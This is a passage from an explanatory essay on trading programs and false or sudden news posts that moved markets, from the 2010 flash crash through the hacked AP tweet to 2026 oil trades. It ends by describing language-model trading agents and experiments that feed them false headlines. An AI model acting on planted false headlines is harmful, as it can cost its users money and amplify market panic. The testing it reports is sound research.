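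At first, other traders absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold either SPY, a large index fund, or the equivalent shares. Their trades passed the selling on to the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts. The E-mini and SPY each fell about 3% in those four minutes. As volume rose, the fund company's program sold faster.

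In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. The buy orders waiting in the book fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

Much of that last drop took place in roughly half a second, when the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, on the sale of 1,100 contracts, according to an account on the SEC's website. On average that week, about 500 contracts were waiting at the best price. If the next few prices had had as many, the same sale would have lowered the best bid by only half a point. The final six points came in five milliseconds, when stop orders for about 400 contracts reached the market. The earlier fall in price had triggered those orders,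 which is direct evidence of the feedback in the model.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it was designed to do when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the price more than six points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no orders could execute, so no sale could set off another. An auction then set the reopening price. The market steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

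CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with restoring liquidity and starting the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. With only one episode, we can't rule out that bargain hunters were about to arrive anyway.

The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold around 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold about 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising quickly.

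### The second crisis, in individual shares

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms had set their systems to stop automatically after an extreme price move, so that people could assess the situation before trading resumed. At about 2:45, many of these systems stopped at once. Staff told the regulators that they then had to work out whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some of the trades, leaving the firms with one half of a transaction. Several also feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

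There had been no catastrophe. These traders were treating the price fall as if it were news, and each firm that withdrew made the fall worse and the imagined disaster more believable to the others. Some went back to trading by hand but could handle only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Dealers that usually traded directly with small investors sent those investors' orders to the exchanges instead, where the orders competed for the few remaining bids.

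In some shares and funds, the only bids left were stub quotes, which market makers post at absurd prices because a rule requires them to always quote a price. Market orders traded at those prices, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Retail stop-loss orders, like those in the example above, made up a large part of this selling.

More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from it. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades that evening, but did not cancel sales made at a 50% loss.

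### What high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues obtained a record of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. Over 15,000 accounts traded. They picked out those that bought and sold all day without building up much of a position. A qualifying account's holding at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day stayed within a much narrower band. They called the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They assigned accounts to these groups using trades from the three days before the crash, so an account that changed its behaviour on 6 May stayed in its group.

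On the three earlier days, the 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading volume. But their combined holdings never exceeded roughly 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. The fund company wanted to sell 75,000. Even if both groups had bought up to those levels and held the contracts, they could have taken less than a tenth of the sale.

To test whether the two groups behaved differently in the crash, the researchers related each group's change in holdings every second to the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. When prices fell, this relationship changed significantly overall for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders. The Market Makers kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the five-second pause, while the High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 shortly before it.

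These 16 accounts could have contributed to the crash without changing how they traded, because on ordinary days they were already very good at selling just before the price dropped. They normally did about 34% of the selling that traded immediately against waiting bids. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell, and 15% for the first 100 at the new price. This fits a strategy called quote sniping, in which a fast trader sells to a slower trader's bid before the slower one can withdraw it. The pattern on 6 May was similar. Quote sniping speeds up a fall when too few other buyers are waiting to quickly replace the bids that snipers take.

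In a 2014 draft of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the final version's abstract, they report only that the traders' trading pattern did not change. This is closer to what the data can establish, because prices and holdings affect each other and the method can't separate cause from effect.

The data have two other gaps. They cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they can't show who withdrew bids. The researchers also classed some fast firms that traded between the futures and stock markets as a different kind of trader, because those firms held larger positions. The study doesn't independently confirm the official account, since the CFTC and SEC staffs based part of that account on an early version of the study.

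### The dispute over causes

The staffs of the CFTC and SEC treated the fund company's sale as central, saying it set off the crash because the market was thin and the program ignored prices. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, nevertheless took the findings to mean there was "no one culprit".

The staff's own figures make it hard to blame the sale alone. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers as a group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, of which the fund company sold only about 35,000. Long-term buyers bought about 50,000, so the remaining 30,000 or so had to go to traders who didn't want to hold them for long. The fund company's program also sold even more contracts during the recovery, which is hard to explain if its selling alone caused the crash. But if everyone else had traded the same amounts, there would have been no shortage of long-term buyers without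 the program's 35,000 contracts.

Other researchers disagree about how aggressive the program was. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, and only waited for buyers to come to it. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately.

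In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader whom the staff findings had not blamed. He traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means trying to mislead other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. In its original complaint, the CFTC (2015) alleged that his software had been running continuously for more than two hours immediately before the price collapsed.

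The program placed four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini's book, always at least three or four price steps above the best ask. It moved the orders whenever the price moved, so they stayed visible but almost never traded. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, and only 81 contracts from those orders traded. The orders were worth $170 million to just over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the book.

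Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud in 2016, and agreed to pay more than $38 million to settle the CFTC's case. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which is less than admitting he caused the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

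Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reexamined the trading data in *The Flash Crash* and considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They blamed market conditions combined with a large, badly executed sale, much as the regulators' staff had done. Joseph Grundfest is a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016).

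The timing supports their view. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began and more than five minutes before the low. Cancelling a large offer to sell should, if anything, raise the price. He also tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times over five years, but only one crash like this occurred.

The case against Sarao has some merit, though. His orders were worth about a twentieth of the fund company's sale, but other traders could see them. The fund company's program released its order in small pieces, so nobody could see its full size. Some buyers may have lowered or cancelled their bids in response to two hours of false supply, and they would not necessarily have come back within a minute. Nobody has measured how many buyers reacted this way. Sarao's admissions don't settle the matter either, because a defendant who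 wants a light sentence has reason to accept the prosecutors' description of events.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking for a single cause. In the model, the fund company's sale mostly affects *D*, while a thin order book, whether from fear or from spoofing, raises *f*. Suppose that the sale doubled *D* from 0.5% to 1%, and that thin trading raised *f* from 0.6 to 0.8. The price then falls by 5%. Without either the sale or the thin trading, it would have fallen by 2.5%. Without both, it would still have fallen by 1.25%, so the two causes don't each account for half of the crash. Nautilus similarly compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, in which the parts affect one another quickly and in ways that are hard to foresee.

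I shouldn't use my own numbers here because nobody has estimated *f* for that afternoon, but the sale is a more likely cause of the crash than the spoofing. It was much larger, it continued the whole time prices fell, and its size matches the shortage of buyers.

### Price spikes faster than human reaction

The final half-second of the E-mini's fall was too short for anyone to respond. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson et al., 2013) reports 18,520 similar events in American shares between 2006 and 2011. It counts a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when the price rose in the same way. Very short events were far more common than the pattern of longer ones would suggest. The paper argues that below roughly a second, people are too slow to take part and the market becomes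 a contest between programs, which crowd into the same few strategies.

In 2012, Golub, Keane and Poon had offered a simpler explanation for many such events. American rules generally stop an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader can avoid this check with an intermarket sweep order, which trades immediately through several price levels on one exchange. The trader must also send orders to take the best prices on the other exchanges. Golub and colleagues found that these sweep orders accounted for most of the small crashes they studied.

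A single sweep order that clears ten price levels produces ten trades in a row at falling prices, which can meet Johnson and colleagues' definition. No other program has to react, so *f* could be zero. Their count shows that prices often move faster than people can follow, but not how often one program's selling sets off another's. The E-mini's last half-second is better evidence of selling that triggers more selling, because the contract trades on only one exchange and the stop orders are on record.

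### Knight Capital and the pound

A burst of orders can also come from a software fault. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American share dealers, switched on new code for routing its customers' orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an abandoned function, and on the eighth server the setting still did so. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, so the function went on sending orders.

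In about 45 minutes, while handling just 212 customer orders, Knight's system made some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million. No headline was involved, and the wider market did not crash. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, and the traders on the other side were mostly glad to trade with it. The fault lasted far longer than the 2010 crash because the orders did not depend on anyone else's reaction and continued until Knight's staff found the source.

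News may have contributed to the pound's crash on 7 October 2016. Just after midnight in London, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar, then recovered much of the loss within minutes. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that the French president, François Hollande, had called for tough negotiations over Britain's departure from the European Union. Some commentators concluded that trading programs had sold pounds in response to the headline.

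The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, published an investigation in January 2017 that found no single cause and treated the article as one possible contributor among several. The time of day contributed greatly, because few experienced currency traders were at work. Banks that had sold options protecting clients against a fall in the pound had to limit their own losses by selling more pounds as it fell, and stop orders added to the selling. The Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures, as it had with the E-mini in 2010, but this time the pause seems to have made matters worse in the main currency market, where some dealers used the futures price to set their quotes and withdrew when it disappeared.

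The article was genuine, and Hollande's position was hardly surprising. If programs did sell in response to it, they may have caused only a small initial fall. Option hedging, stop orders and the absence of dealers may have caused most of the 9% drop.

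## False and genuine posts that moved markets

Investigators could not establish whether trading programs reacted to the Hollande article. The false report of explosions at the White House in April 2013 is a better case to study because it came without warning and its timestamp is exact to the second, but people still disagree about whether software or humans sold first.

### The hacked Associated Press account

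At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, this message appeared on the Associated Press's Twitter account: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Syrian Electronic Army, hackers who supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. They had probably obtained the account's password by sending fraudulent emails to the agency's staff a few hours earlier, according to The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again*. Bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon eight days before, so another attack was easy to believe.

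The most detailed record of how the market reacted to the false tweet from AP's hacked account is in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016), which uses nearly complete data on that day's trades and quotes from the Toronto Stock Exchange. The mid price of a fund listed there that tracks the S&P 500 fell from C$18.085 to C$17.915, or 0.95%, in just over two minutes. At 1:10:02 an AP reporter, Sam Hananel, tweeted that hackers had taken over the account. Four seconds later another journalist posted from the White House basement that the account seemed hacked. The fund then recovered about as quickly as it had fallen.

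Reports differ slightly on the size of the fall. The Dow Jones index lost 143.5 points according to R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015), 145 according to The TRADE, and more than 150 according to WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*. All three are about 1%. The best-known figure for the loss of share value, $136.5 billion, is a Reuters estimate for the S&P 500, according to KQED. WatersTechnology gives $121 billion. The sources may have compared the low with different starting prices. Oil prices and bond yields also fell briefly, and most share indexes ended the day higher than they began. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide trading halt.

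### Who sold first

Eric Hunsader, who ran Nanex, thought people had made the first trades. He told Fortune that high-frequency firms did not react until 15 seconds after the post, whereas most trading programs respond within milliseconds. He said most programs that use news act only on specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. In his view, programs that follow prices joined in once the selling had started, and 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds.

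*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, a Wall Street Journal article (Rogow, 2013), gives the opposite account. It treats it as known that the selling began with a program that searched trusted news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". A programmer told Rogow that any computer science graduate could write such a program in less than a day, so a small firm could have run it. High-speed firms that trade on momentum would then have added to the selling. But regulators had not identified the firm, and Rogow cites no trading records. Two of the people he quotes worked for companies that sold software or social media data to traders.

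Rogow's better evidence is about programs that did not sell. Some firms' systems checked the post against other verified sources, the location of tweets and movements in the wider market. When nothing confirmed the explosions, these systems shut themselves off and missed the crash. This is good evidence that software was reading Twitter that afternoon, but not that a program with weaker checks made the first sale.

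The 15-second delay doesn't settle the question either. A person can read a twelve-word post and place an order in that time. But a program that waited for a certain number of retweets would also have needed several seconds, and R&D World reports that users retweeted the post 4,000 times in less than five minutes. Software at a company such as Dataminr may also have spotted the post and alerted a human trader, who then sold. Whether to count that sale as automated isn't obvious.

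By 1:10:00, 489 securities in the Toronto data had fallen, 219 had risen and 1,405 had not moved. Banks tended to fall and mining companies to rise. A program that sold everything when it saw the word "explosion" would not by itself have produced this pattern. People who thought about which companies would suffer could have produced it, but so could programs that buy mining shares whenever the main index drops. Baldauf and Mollner could see which brokerage firm handled a trade, but not whether the firm's client was a person or a machine.

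Software probably did much of the selling after the first half-minute, since it accounted for so much ordinary trading. The public evidence doesn't identify the first seller.

### Did the algorithms work as designed?

Tero Karppi, a media scholar at the University at Buffalo, and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research examined the crash in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*. They describe how software that searches Twitter for anything that might matter to its clients had become connected to software that trades, linking conversations between people to markets in which machines act on one another's orders. In a passage quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How Your Tweets Could Crash The Global Economy*, they argue that when "someone or something" starts to sell in earnest, others imitate the selling.

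Karppi told R&D World that the crash was an example of algorithms working as designed, though many commentators called it a system failure. The Associated Press was a trusted source with millions of followers, and people were rapidly repeating its post. A program that weighs trust and popularity should have rated the post as extremely important. The crash could therefore happen without a malfunction like the one in Knight Capital's order router in 2012.

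Karppi's phrase reasonably describes a program that sold on the post. Its owner may have been content with the result, because acting before checking can pay on average. But the systems that shut themselves off also worked as designed, since their owners had chosen to require more confirmation. The phrase therefore applies both to the programs that sold and to the ones that stayed out, so it can't by itself explain why prices fell.

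Karppi and Crawford acknowledge in their abstract that the speed of the crash and the proprietary code make it hard to establish a causal link between social media and trading algorithms. They rely on published commentaries, and most of the commentators could not see the code either. Their paper is therefore an interpretation of what probably happened. Regulators could learn more. With records like those Kirilenko and colleagues used to study the 2010 flash crash, they could see which accounts sold first and ask the owners why.

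In a later essay, *Humans are losing the battle against social media algorithms*, Karppi (2015) compares the hoax with an accurate post. On 28 April 2015 Selerity, a company that analyses content for investors, tweeted Twitter's quarterly earnings before Twitter had published them. Twitter's share price plunged six seconds later. Karppi calls both events crashes, but Selerity's figures were correct, so the people who sold had learned something true about the company, and a denial could not restore the price. In both cases, traders acted within seconds on text that they had little time to check.

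The Conversation puts less blame on software for the 2013 sell-off, pointing out that people sold too, and with less excuse. A human reader should have been better than a program at noticing that the capital letter in "Explosions" and the use of Obama's first name were unusual for the agency, and that no other news organisation had the story. The criticism is a bit harsh on someone who had seconds to decide, but it corrects the assumption that a human trader would have waited.

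BuzzFeed News found that much of the press had another reading of the crash, as evidence that the system worked well. Programs detected a report from a reliable agency, responded, and reversed course when it turned out to be false. The size of the fall gives this reading some support. Suppose a real attack of this kind would have cut share prices by 5%, roughly what the S&P 500 lost on the day trading resumed after the attacks of September 2001. If traders thought the post had a 19% chance of being true, the rational response was a fall of 0.19 × 5%, or 0.95%. By that standard the market was quite sceptical.

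The calculation assumes that prices had finished falling, but they may have stopped because the denial arrived. The timing suggests this, since the Toronto fund reached its low at about the moment that Hananel posted. Prices recovered quickly, but only after two journalists who happened to be in a position to know had quickly said the post was false. If AP's staff had taken half an hour to notice the hack, the recovery might have taken that long too.

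### The false tariff pause

The second case began with a genuine statement by a government official. In early April 2025, President Trump announced high tariffs on imports from many countries, and share prices fell sharply. At about 8:30 a.m. on Monday 7 April, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied only that the president would decide. Less than two hours later, users of X, formerly Twitter, were sharing a false headline that Hassett had said Trump was considering such a pause for every country except China.

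The following sequence of events comes from NPR and from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 | The S&P 500 begins a ten-minute rise |
| 10:09 | The person behind an X account called Walter Bloomberg sees the headline, by his own account |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a small X account, posts the earliest copy that reporters found |
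| 10:12 | T3 Live, another X account, posts it, and traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg posts it to more than 850,000 followers |
| 10:15 | A CNBC presenter reads it aloud and says the channel will try to find the source |
| 10:18 | CNBC shows it in an on-screen banner, and the S&P 500's gain reaches $2.4 trillion |
| 10:20 | Reuters publishes it, citing CNBC |
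| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost $2.5 trillion since 10:18 |

The White House denied the report, Walter Bloomberg deleted the post, CNBC corrected itself on air and Reuters withdrew its story. The S&P 500 had opened down 4.7% and was up 3.4% at one point. It closed down 0.2%, after its widest one-day range since March 2020.

People made several of the decisions that spread this headline. Walter Bloomberg is an anonymous account that often copies Bloomberg News headlines but has no connection to the company. Its owner told the Journal that he could not find the story on the main news services. He traced it to a post by T3, saw that the market had risen 4.5%, and concluded that the headline was reliable. A CNBC employee put the story in the banner, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it, and Reuters then relied on CNBC.

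Walter Bloomberg's reasoning was circular, because the headline had probably caused the rise he took as confirmation. Trading firms made a similar mistake in May 2010, when they feared that falling prices meant a catastrophe they had not heard about. But Walter Bloomberg passed his conclusion on to hundreds of thousands of people as news. CNBC told the Journal that its staff were "chasing the news of the market moves", so the newsroom was also looking for a story to explain the price.

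The times in the table aren't quite consistent. The owner of Walter Bloomberg remembers seeing the headline at 10:09, two minutes before the first known copy, and prices had started to rise even earlier. He may have misremembered, or there may have been an earlier post that nobody has found. The person behind Hammer Capital told reporters that the information came from "trading desks", which would suggest that professional traders were already sharing the rumour in private messages. Hammer Capital had only 692 followers by the Journal's count, or just over 1,100 by NPR's, so it is unlikely to have caused a multitrillion-dollar rise within a minute.

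If the times are roughly right, neither Reuters nor CNBC can have started the rise. The market had made its whole $2.4 trillion gain by 10:18, two minutes before Reuters published anything, and CNBC's banner appeared at about the peak. Both newsrooms made the report more believable and may have delayed the reversal.

The sequence also doesn't show how much software contributed. Wealth Professional attributes the swing to headlines that triggered high-frequency trading, but gives no trading data. The Reuters headline may have reached machine-readable feeds, but only after the peak. The rise lasted ten minutes, which gave people ample time to buy. Programs could also have been buying, in response to the posts on X or to the rising price.

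The tariff headline was also much harder to disprove than the report of explosions at the White House. People near the building could see that it was intact, but nobody outside the administration could know what Trump was considering. Two days later he did announce a 90-day pause for most countries but not China, and shares rose by more than 9% that day. The report of 7 April was still false, since Hassett had not said it, but it was not foolish to believe it.

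### United Airlines, the Pentagon and the SEC

In September 2008 a Florida newspaper's website displayed a link to an undated, six-year-old article about United Airlines' bankruptcy, from which the airline had since recovered. Google's news software found the article and treated it as new. On 8 September an employee of an investment research firm came across it in a search and sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which most professional traders use. Shares of United's parent company fell 76% within minutes, from about $12 to $3, before Nasdaq halted trading. United denied that it had filed for bankruptcy again, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11%.

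In this case, a person's mistake followed a program's. The speed of the fall suggests that trading software joined in, but nobody has shown how much of the selling it did. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, by Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, later found that the share price stayed lower than expected for several more days, so a full correction can take much longer than the first rebound.

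On the morning of 22 May 2023, several X accounts shared a picture, probably AI-generated, of black smoke beside the Pentagon. One account had a name resembling Bloomberg's and a verification badge, which by then anyone could buy. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, and the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The move was so small that ordinary trading could explain part of it, and there is no public evidence of who sold.

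On 9 January 2024 hackers used the SEC's account on X to announce falsely that the agency had approved the first American funds to hold bitcoin directly. They had taken control of the phone number linked to the account, and the SEC had left two-factor authentication, a second login check, switched off. The agency's chairman denied the announcement about 15 minutes later. According to the US Justice Department, bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction. The SEC approved the funds the next day. As with the tariff pause, traders had been expecting the news. Because the post came from the account of the agency that could confirm it, a program that accepted only official accounts would have treated it as genuine.

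A story can apparently move prices even if nobody presents it as fact. In February 2026 Citrini Research published a scenario, labelled as hypothetical, in which artificial intelligence pushes American unemployment above 10% by 2028 and share prices fall by 38%. The post spread widely, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, links it to a bout of selling. The evidence for this link is much weaker than in the other cases. Investors had already been selling shares in software companies for weeks, and people read the long essay over a weekend, so there was no precise moment at which prices should have reacted. The S&P 500 was also less than 2% below its level a month earlier.

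### A genuine post and the trades before it

On 23 March 2026, unexplained trades came before a genuine post by Trump. The United States was at war with Iran, which had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for much of the world's oil. Trump had threatened to destroy Iran's power plants if it did not reopen the strait by that Monday. At 7:05 a.m. New York time, he wrote on Truth Social that he was postponing the attacks for five days and that talks were under way.

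Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, fell by as much as 15% within minutes, according to Newsmax's *Oil Traders Bet $500 Million Before Trump Delayed Iran Strike* (2026), a Reuters report. In the minute of the post, traders exchanged more than 13,000 oil futures contracts, each for 1,000 barrels. Futures on the S&P 500 rose by more than 2.5%, according to The Deep Dive's *Someone Bought $1.5 Billion in Futures Before Trump’s Iran Post*. Iran denied that any talks were taking place, and some of the move reversed. Brent, which had dropped from $112 a barrel to about $99, was back up to just below $104 by the next day.

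The unusual trading took place about 15 minutes before the post. Reuters counted 5,100 oil contracts, worth more than $500 million, between 6:49 and 6:50, most of them apparently from aggressive sellers. According to CBS News, the Financial Times counted about 6,200 contracts worth $580 million in the same minute, compared with the usual 700 or so. AFP's *Oil, stock trading spiked before Trump's Iran remarks* (2026) gives only 734 contracts for that minute but 2,168 for the next. AFP may have counted a single type of contract. Reports based on longer periods give higher values, such as the Wall Street Journal's figure of more than $800 million. Bloomberg also found that over $2 billion of S&P 500 futures traded within two minutes, according to Anadolu's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading*.

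Software reading Trump's Truth Social post could only have affected trading from 7:05 onwards, so it can't explain the oil sales at 6:49. Those sales raise the question of whether somebody knew about the decision in advance and sold before the public heard. Even from 7:05 onwards, a count of contracts per minute can't distinguish a program that sold in the first second from a person who sold in the fortieth.

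Automated reading is another possible explanation for the earlier trades. At 6:50 the news outlet Semafor published a 111-word article with a headline about the White House looking for a way out of the war. Some of the firms that regulators contacted said this headline had prompted their trades, according to Mint's *Flurry of suspicious oil trades worth $800 million triggers regulatory probe*, a Wall Street Journal report. Software could easily have scored the headline as a sign that oil prices would fall, but a person could have concluded the same nearly as fast.

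The article could have caused the sales only if it appeared before them, and the difference may be a matter of seconds. AFP's counts put the larger burst after 6:50, when traders could have read the article, but counts by Reuters and the Financial Times show thousands of contracts changing hands in the minute before. The published times are rounded to the minute, however, and an article that appeared on a news feed at 6:49:50 might carry a time of 6:50 on the website. Traders might also have sold for different reasons, one on private information, others on the headline, and others because the price was falling.

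The trading records that the Journal saw show that some firms relied on automated strategies that use many sources of data, while others entered at least part of their trades by hand. Qube Research & Technologies, one of at least three firms in which the regulator took an interest, said that its models don't bet on a single political event. Jane Street gained about $19 million on oil futures that day, and Jump Trading lost about $15 million. These figures cover the whole day and leave out related bets, so they are weak evidence of what any firm knew at 6:49. Nobody has accused any of the firms of wrongdoing.

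By mid-April the CFTC was examining the trades, along with a bet of about $950 million placed hours before a ceasefire on 7 April. It asked the exchanges for the codes that identify who entered each order, according to CNA's *US probes suspicious oil trades made before Trump Iran pivots, source says*. In May, news organisations reported that the Justice Department was investigating too.

In October Bloomberg reported that CFTC analysts had formally referred the trades to the agency's enforcement staff, and that a senior adviser to the chairman had then ordered them to retract the referral. A CFTC official told Bloomberg that the analysis had focused on the United States and that the agency's leaders wanted a broader international review. The CFTC's head of enforcement has since said that the investigation remains open, according to TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation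 of Oil Futures Trades* (19 November). No inquiry has publicly established that anyone traded on inside information.

### Who loses when prices recover

Most shareholders lost nothing when $136.5 billion disappeared from the value of the S&P 500 in 2013. That figure is the fall in price multiplied by all the shares in the index, and nearly all of their owners simply held them for the five minutes until prices recovered. Only people who traded at the false prices gained or lost. A fall of 0.95% worth $136.5 billion implies that the shares were worth about $14 trillion in total. If 0.05% of them, or $7 billion, changed hands at prices averaging 0.5% too low, sellers would have lost about $35 million to buyers.

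The people most likely to have lost money were those who sold near the bottom, many of whom never read the post. An investor with 1,000 units of the Toronto fund and a stop order at C$17.95 might have sold at C$17.91. Buying the units back at C$18.09 a few minutes later would have cost C$180 more than the sale had raised, or 1% of the holding. A pension fund that was already selling would also have lost money by selling at the lower price, and it would not have bought the shares back. Hunsader told Fortune that such events cause "a lot of paper cuts" but that nobody suffers badly.

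Slower market makers also did worse than faster ones. Baldauf and Mollner ranked 90 participants in the Toronto market, mostly brokerage firms, by how quickly their clients had posted quotes at new prices that morning. Immediately after the tweet, clients of the faster firms cancelled their old quotes, while the slower firms bought at prices that were about to fall. Once prices had dropped, the faster firms posted new quotes first and got more of the business. A fast firm earned C$0.79 a second more from its waiting orders than a typical slow one.

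That adds up to only about C$110 over the 140 seconds that the authors studied, though they note that an average firm earns a similar amount from such trades. They also valued every position at the price at 1:10:00, two seconds before the first denial, because they wanted to know how traders respond to real news. In fact, a slow market maker that bought at C$18.08 and kept the shares had recovered its loss a few minutes later, while one that panicked and sold at C$17.91 had not. The study is therefore strong evidence that speed protects market makers from bad news, but weaker evidence about who lost money in this hoax.

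Buyers lose money in a false rally. Someone who bought at the peak on 7 April 2025 and sold at the close lost about 3.5%, though those who held until Wednesday profited from the real tariff pause.

The worst losses came in 2008, because United's shares fell the furthest. A shareholder who sold 1,000 shares at $3 received $3,000 for a holding that was worth $10,920 by the end of the day, and Nasdaq let the trades stand. When a post is true, traders who lose money on it cannot wait for the price to recover. A trader who bought one Brent contract at $112 just before Trump's announcement was down $13,000 when the price reached $99. If the seller already knew about the announcement, the buyer lost that money for lack of the same information.

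## Trading agents built on language models

Records of past hoaxes rarely show whether a person or a program traded first. Researchers can avoid that problem by building a trading program, running it on the same market data with and without a false headline, and comparing its decisions. Several groups have done this with language-model trading agents, systems in which a large language model reads market data and text and chooses trades.

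### From text to trade

Suppose an agent trades shares in Marlow Motors. Before each decision, ordinary software collects the latest price, indicators calculated from past prices, the number of shares and available cash in the account, and recent headlines. It puts this into a written prompt, along with standing instructions such as "follow the price trend". The language model replies in a fixed format with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and perhaps prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. A link to a broker turns the reply into an order.

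A trading agent can be a small program. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built theirs from 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Other designs divide the work, such as the simulated trading firm in *TradingAgents* (2024), which has seven roles, including a news analyst, a trader and a risk manager.

Unlike the news-trading programs described earlier, a language-model agent may have no cut-off scores chosen by a designer, such as a minimum probability that a report is true. The model weighs the headline against everything else in the prompt, so the owner can find out which reports the agent will act on only by testing it.

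### What retail brokers allow

In 2026 several brokers began letting ordinary customers use such agents. *Best Agentic Trading Platforms for 2026*, by Finder, a comparison site that earns money from featured partners, lists five platforms. They differ in how much they let the model decide.

The American broker Public began rolling out its agents on 31 March (Public, 2026). The customer describes a plan in words and approves it once, and the agent carries it out whenever its conditions are met. According to the company's help pages, its agents don't recommend trades. A false headline therefore matters only if the plan depends on news. Finance Magnates' *Trim Banks If Fed Cuts Rates* describes such plans, including trades that depend on the policy of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

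Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate account, which holds only the money they deposit there. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs use external services. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the available tools, which include fetching live prices, simulating an order and placing one. The list contains no news source, so the agent has to get news another way, such as through the AI service's own web search. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests asking an agent to look at "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes" to build a case for and against a share.

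By the end of October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* described approval of each trade as the default and agents that trade continuously as "coming soon". The company does not supervise outside agents, and customers bear the losses.

Interactive Brokers began more cautiously. *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) reported that clients had to approve every order at the launch on 1 June. By late October, Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* also advertised "Autonomous Trading", which doesn't require approval for each order. To qualify, a client must make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, approving each one. The agent then trades from a separate partition that holds only cash the client has assigned to it, and it can't borrow money or sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in their price (short selling). Elsewhere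 the same page calls the service "planned", so it is unclear how many clients could use it by then.

Having a person approve an agent's orders slows the agent down, but that person may know nothing about the news beyond what the agent has told them.

### Fifteen shares and 10,000 decisions

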